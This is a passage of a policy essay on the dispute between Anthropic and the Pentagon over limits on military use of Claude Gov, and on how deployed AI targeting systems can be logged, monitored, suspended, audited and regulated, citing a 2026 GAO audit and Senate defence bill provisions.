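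The Council on Foreign Relations describes the first clause as a ban on "kill switches" that answers the question of who controls a deployed system. On the facts found in California, Claude Gov would already have complied, because Anthropic had no such switch. It is less clear how the clause applies to trained refusals. A model that refuses to plan a strike prevents one use of the system, but the government may have approved the model knowing that it would refuse. The memorandum does not mention licence terms. A supplier that insists on them could still lose its contract if officials decide that the terms conflict with the policy of removing barriers to adoption.

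### Limits based on reliability

The first argument against supplier limits is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding, and a military court can try a commander, but none of them can dismiss a company's chief executive. According to the California court, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

This objection is strong against a company that wants to approve operations one by one, but weaker against a limit that everyone knows in advance. For example, helicopter makers state a maximum load, and commanders plan around it. However, a pilot can exceed that load in an emergency and answer for it afterwards, whereas a contractual ban doesn't allow this.

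Suppose a company's tests show that its model labels one ambulance in 50 as a military vehicle. A government lawyer might conclude that a commander could lawfully use the model in an autonomous drone under some conditions, such as over a desert, but the model would be no better at recognising ambulances. NSPM-11 itself requires AI to be reliable as well as lawful, so allowing "any lawful use" does not resolve the company's objection about reliability.

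The maker, too, may not know important facts, such as whether there are ambulances in the area or whether the alternative is an older weapon that makes more mistakes. Its judgement also goes out of date. Katsas said at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Amodei's statement gave no error rate or test result that would lead Anthropic to lift its limit on autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could not know what it had to prove.

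For limits of this kind, the company should have to hand over its evidence, and the government should make the final decision. After independent tests, a named official could issue a written decision overruling the company's warning. The Pentagon has weakened its case for having the final say by cutting its testing office and telling staff to provide new models within 30 days of release. A company has more reason to refuse to sell a product for a dangerous task when the customer can't check it properly.

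### Limits based on values

Anthropic's engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. If buying location records is legal but shouldn't be, Congress can ban it for every agency and supplier. A supplier's contract limits only the use of its own product, and the agency can go to a competitor. Anyone who supports a supplier's right to impose its values because they agree with Anthropic's must also accept that a company with different values could refuse to help defend an ally whom voters want to defend.

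Elections are a poor check on a programme that voters don't know about. The government's own lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful, and a supplier may be one of the few outsiders able to object. A company is also entitled to refuse work it finds wrong. The Pentagon didn't need to accept Anthropic's terms, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported the company's argument that the government could choose not to buy Claude.

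The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. Lin found that existing rules seemed to cover subcontractors, and she found no explanation in the record of why those rules would be inadequate. If she is right, the Pentagon could have protected its operations without a label that damaged Anthropic's other business.

In practice, limits based on reliability and limits based on values overlap. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a claim about reliability. It also said that dropping its limits on weapons and surveillance would contradict its "deeply held values". One way to separate them is to ask whether a good enough test result would persuade the company to drop a limit. If it would, the Pentagon and the company can agree on the test. If nothing would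 persuade it, they should probably stop working together before soldiers come to depend on the product.

It is much harder for a military and a supplier to part once the supplier's system is in use. Trump's order allowed up to six months to replace Claude, which was still in use inside Maven when the United States began its campaign against Iran the day after he issued the order. A supplier that left without notice then could endanger troops and civilians who had no part in the dispute. A contract could require the supplier to keep the existing version running on the old terms while the military tests a replacement, as Amodei offered to do.

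## Oversight after an AI system is in use

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov after delivery, so only the Pentagon could have noticed if the model had started to misread reports. Catching such errors requires records, regular checks, a way to report mistakes, someone with the power to stop the software, and a reviewer from outside the unit that uses it.

### What a unit has to keep and check

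If an intelligence staff uses software that proposes targets, an investigator reviewing a proposal months later needs the images and reports the software used, its output as the officer saw it, including any warnings, and a record of what the officer did next. The investigator also needs the software's version number, because an updated model may produce different output from the same data. A list of approved targets contains almost none of this information.

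A headquarters can store an AI system's logs cheaply. A munition that dives on its target destroys its own log, so it has to transmit the data before impact, and an enemy who is jamming the link will block the transmission.

Staff can monitor performance by regularly giving the software cases to which they know the answer, but detecting a decline this way can take weeks. Suppose a detector normally misses 5% of hostile vehicles, and after the enemy changes its camouflage it misses 10%. In 20 test cases, the expected number of misses would rise only from one to two, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200 cases, the staff could set an alarm at 16 misses. The alarm would catch the decline about 86% of the time, and go off by mistake about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. A unit that ran ten test cases a day would need nearly three weeks to collect 200.

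Near misses provide evidence faster than wrongful strikes alone. If reviewers catch 29 of every 30 wrong targets, a force that studies only wrongful strikes learns from one error and ignores the other 29. But an analyst who nearly approved a strike on a clinic has good reason not to report it. A military could copy most of the system that American civil aviation has used since 1976 to deal with a similar problem. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes the names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

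Someone also needs the authority to suspend the software and a practical way to do so. An officer whose only option during a campaign was to switch off all of Maven would probably leave it on. It would be easier to turn off one function, such as the ranking of targets, and keep the map.

Someone outside the unit should review the record, because a staff that has just struck a thousand targets won't want to find a fault in its own work. The supplier's engineers may have to help diagnose a fault, but they should not be the only reviewers. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake.

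The United States and Britain have some of these arrangements:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Traceability is one of the Pentagon's AI principles, but no public rule lists what staff must save for each recommendation | Auditors can examine the evidence behind yearly statements of assurance; the ministry has not published how much raw output that includes |
| Monitoring | The September 2026 software instruction requires it, subject to exceptions | JSP 936 requires it |
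| Incidents and near misses | The services investigate accidents, but there is no publicly known repository for AI failures | The Defence Safety Authority investigates serious accidents, and aircrew report near misses; no equivalent for AI is publicly known |
| Suspension | Commanders can stop using a tool, and the principles call for a way to deactivate it | Staff must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds |
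| Outside reader | Congress, its auditors, and the Pentagon's inspector general | Parliament's Defence Committee and the National Audit Office |

A November 2024 evaluation by the American inspector general examined how the Pentagon governed its AI office (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). Such reviews examine an organisation every few years. Neither country is publicly known to have anyone outside the chain of command who routinely reads a targeting system's logs.

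### The October 2026 audit

The best public evidence on how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that GAO, Congress's audit agency, published on 14 October 2026 at a Senate committee's request. GAO compared projects with six "foundational tenets" for responsible AI that the deputy defense secretary issued in May 2021. The tenets cover matters such as governance, verification and monitoring, and a 2022 plan set out 64 tasks for applying them.

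The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI are weaker than most of its rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

The auditors surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and software agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the answers were as follows:

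- Four organisations reported that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven expected that someone would.
- Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not.
- All ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

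The answers on monitoring are the most worrying, although some projects were at an early stage. The four projects that found no risks are probably more concerning than the six that found some, because a team that examines a new system carefully will usually find risks.

These results can't show how common the problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if the auditors had picked ten at random, finding problems in four would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth told staff to move faster in his January 2026 strategy, so it offers little evidence about that strategy's effect.

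The findings about the central offices don't depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services were supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during those months. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or meeting schedule.

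The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. In August 2025, the division's parent, the chief digital and AI office, stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes speeding up AI.

Two practical gaps would make it harder to investigate an AI system's failure. In 2024 the Department of Defense listed free software for testing AI among its achievements, but the Marine Corps told auditors that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the riskiest work takes place. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

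GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but had done neither by 22 October and did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Its AI officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

Agreement may not lead to action. After the 2023 audit of its AI workforce, the Pentagon promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but asked for more money to finish. GAO had received no further information by September 2025, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on its earlier recommendations. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also found that Pentagon policies did not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, so one office could unknowingly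 repeat another's mistake.

### How a civilian-harm investigation works

The American military uses a different process for strikes that may have killed civilians than for software faults. Suppose local journalists report that a bomb killed eight workers in a furniture workshop that was on the target list as a rocket storage site.

When someone reports that a strike harmed civilians, staff first check whether US forces struck that place at that time. If they did, an assessment team collects the drone video, strike records, satellite images and outside reports, then decides whether it is more likely than not that the strike harmed civilians. A commander can also order a formal investigation, in which an officer interviews those involved, looks for the cause, and recommends changes or discipline. The military may acknowledge the deaths, pay the families, refer someone for prosecution or do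 nothing further.

The quality of the evidence varies widely. In 2021 the New York Times journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments from the air war against Islamic State and found that investigators had visited the strike site in only one case. An investigator who relies on the same overhead video as the strike team may repeat its mistake.

Records can also go missing. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry said that video of the attack no longer existed, but found it at an air base weeks after an independent commission reported on the attack in January 2025.

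### Whether the software made a difference

An investigator may be able to prove that software recommended a workshop as a target and still not know whether the recommendation influenced the decision to strike it. The target file may list a satellite image and an intercepted call without recording that software connected them. The officers may sincerely believe they reached their own conclusion, because people often don't notice that they are deferring to a machine. The investigator may also not ask about the software's influence, since the commander who approved the strike is responsible either way.

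Better logs would solve only part of this. They could settle the dispute over whether staff saw warnings before the Minab strike, for example, but not show what an officer would have decided without the software.

Suppose tests with planted errors show that reviewers miss 20 of every 100 wrong targets when they work alone, and 30 when software has recommended the target. If the recommendation never helps anyone spot an error, it causes 10 of those 30 misses, so the chance that it caused any single miss is one in three. An investigator who applies a "more likely than not" standard to each case would clear the software all 30 times, although it caused 10 of the misses.

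A military force needs to study many decisions together as well as investigate each bad one. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own judgement of some targets before they see the AI system's recommendation. This would take extra time, but investigators could then compare those judgements with the final decisions.

### Fewer people to investigate

The Pentagon expanded this work in 2022, when it adopted a plan to put civilian-harm specialists in its commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that Pentagon leaders intended to close the centre and the policy office responsible for the plan. The defense secretary can't repeal the law, but the centre could keep its legal status with very few staff.

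Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one by the time of the Iran campaign. If one in 50 of the 13,500 American strikes produced a report of civilian deaths, and each report took two working days to assess, the reports would require 540 working days, which is under three months for ten people but more than two years for one. By then Central Command would probably have replaced the software, and many of the officers would have moved to other jobs.

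### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting some of these duties into law. Its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI but attaches conditions. Arms Control Today describes the main ones.

Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop what it is doing. The draft also calls for fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and for enough monitoring data to reach the people in charge. It is unclear whether limits set before launch would satisfy these requirements, or the controllability that NSPM-11 requires, for a drone that loses its radio link.

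The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The data is easier to record, since a system can save an image, a label and a confidence score. The logic of a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and an investigator could not tell from a record of them why the network mistook a workshop for a rocket store. With a saved copy of the model, engineers could at least run the same image again and see what changes the answer.

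An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Navy recorded a fault, the Army could learn of it before encountering a similar one. The repository's usefulness would depend largely on whether people could report mistakes without harming their careers, and on who could read the entries.

The draft would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, with criteria for testing, so the Pentagon could no longer drop the review by rewriting Directive 3000.09. The wording on "appropriate levels of human judgment" would become law too, along with a new phrase, "ultimate human responsibility". The new phrase makes it harder to blame the machine but does little to help an officer decide how much checking is enough.

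Finally, the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The 2024 White House framework contained a related ban until the Trump administration revoked it. The proposed ban covers the decision but apparently not the information behind it. If AI analysed satellite data and falsely reported five incoming missiles, as the Soviet system did in 1983, a president could order a launch in response without breaking the law.

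### The rival bills

The committee took most of this text from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also used large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force.

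Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand had their own bills. Gillibrand's would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, although surveillance had been one of the two issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

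Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued that important gaps remained in protection for civilians. One gap appears to be that the incident repository would track system failures, whereas a strike can kill civilians when the software works as designed but relies on an outdated database.

### The final bill

By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Marcia Smith, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

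It is unclear how much of the Senate's AI framework the final text keeps. Human supervision of AI, target-selection records, an incident repository and nuclear launch do not appear in the procurement or research section headings of the print from the U.S. House of Representatives, but negotiators could have put those provisions in a later part of the bill. The bill provides for a "test and evaluation repository", but the heading places it with the Pentagon's test ranges, which suggests it is for test data, not records of failures in the field.

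Another section covers the operational testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Hegseth abolished the deputies' posts in 2025, and the office removed its unclassified reports from its website in 2026. The section's heading suggests that Congress intends to reverse at least part of both decisions.

### Law or policy

The usual objection to putting such rules in law is that AI changes faster than Congress can update them. A requirement for manual control may already make little sense for a swarm of 500 drones, since no operator could fly them all. The law on the testing office is already out of date because it does not expressly cover fast-track programmes.

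Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so it has more chances to correct a mistake in defence law than in most fields. Lawmakers can also write duties that will still apply when today's models are replaced, such as requiring staff to save a system's inputs and outputs, which later systems will also have.

The opposite objection is that officials can withdraw a policy whenever it gets in their way, or have the Barrier Removal Board waive it. The 2024 framework lasted about 20 months.

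Reporting on civilian deaths allows a fairly direct comparison between presidential orders and laws. In 2016 President Obama ordered intelligence officials to publish a yearly count of deaths from strikes outside war zones. The following year Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties from its own operations. President Trump revoked Obama's requirement in 2019, and the public lost its only official count that included CIA strikes. The Pentagon's report continued because the law still required it.

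A law cannot guarantee that anyone does the work well. The testing office and the civilian protection centre both have a legal basis, but Hegseth cut the testing office and reportedly tried to close the centre. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. These disagreements give Congress a reason to specify staffing and reports as well as duties.

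The basic duties belong in law because the danger that they will be withdrawn seems greater than the danger that they will become outdated. These duties are keeping records, reporting failures, letting someone outside the unit read the records and reports, and leaving nuclear launch to people. The Pentagon is better placed to set acceptable error rates, test methods and how long staff must keep logs, because these will need frequent changes. Congress could still allow emergency waivers if each one expired after a few months and the defence committees received the reasons in writing.
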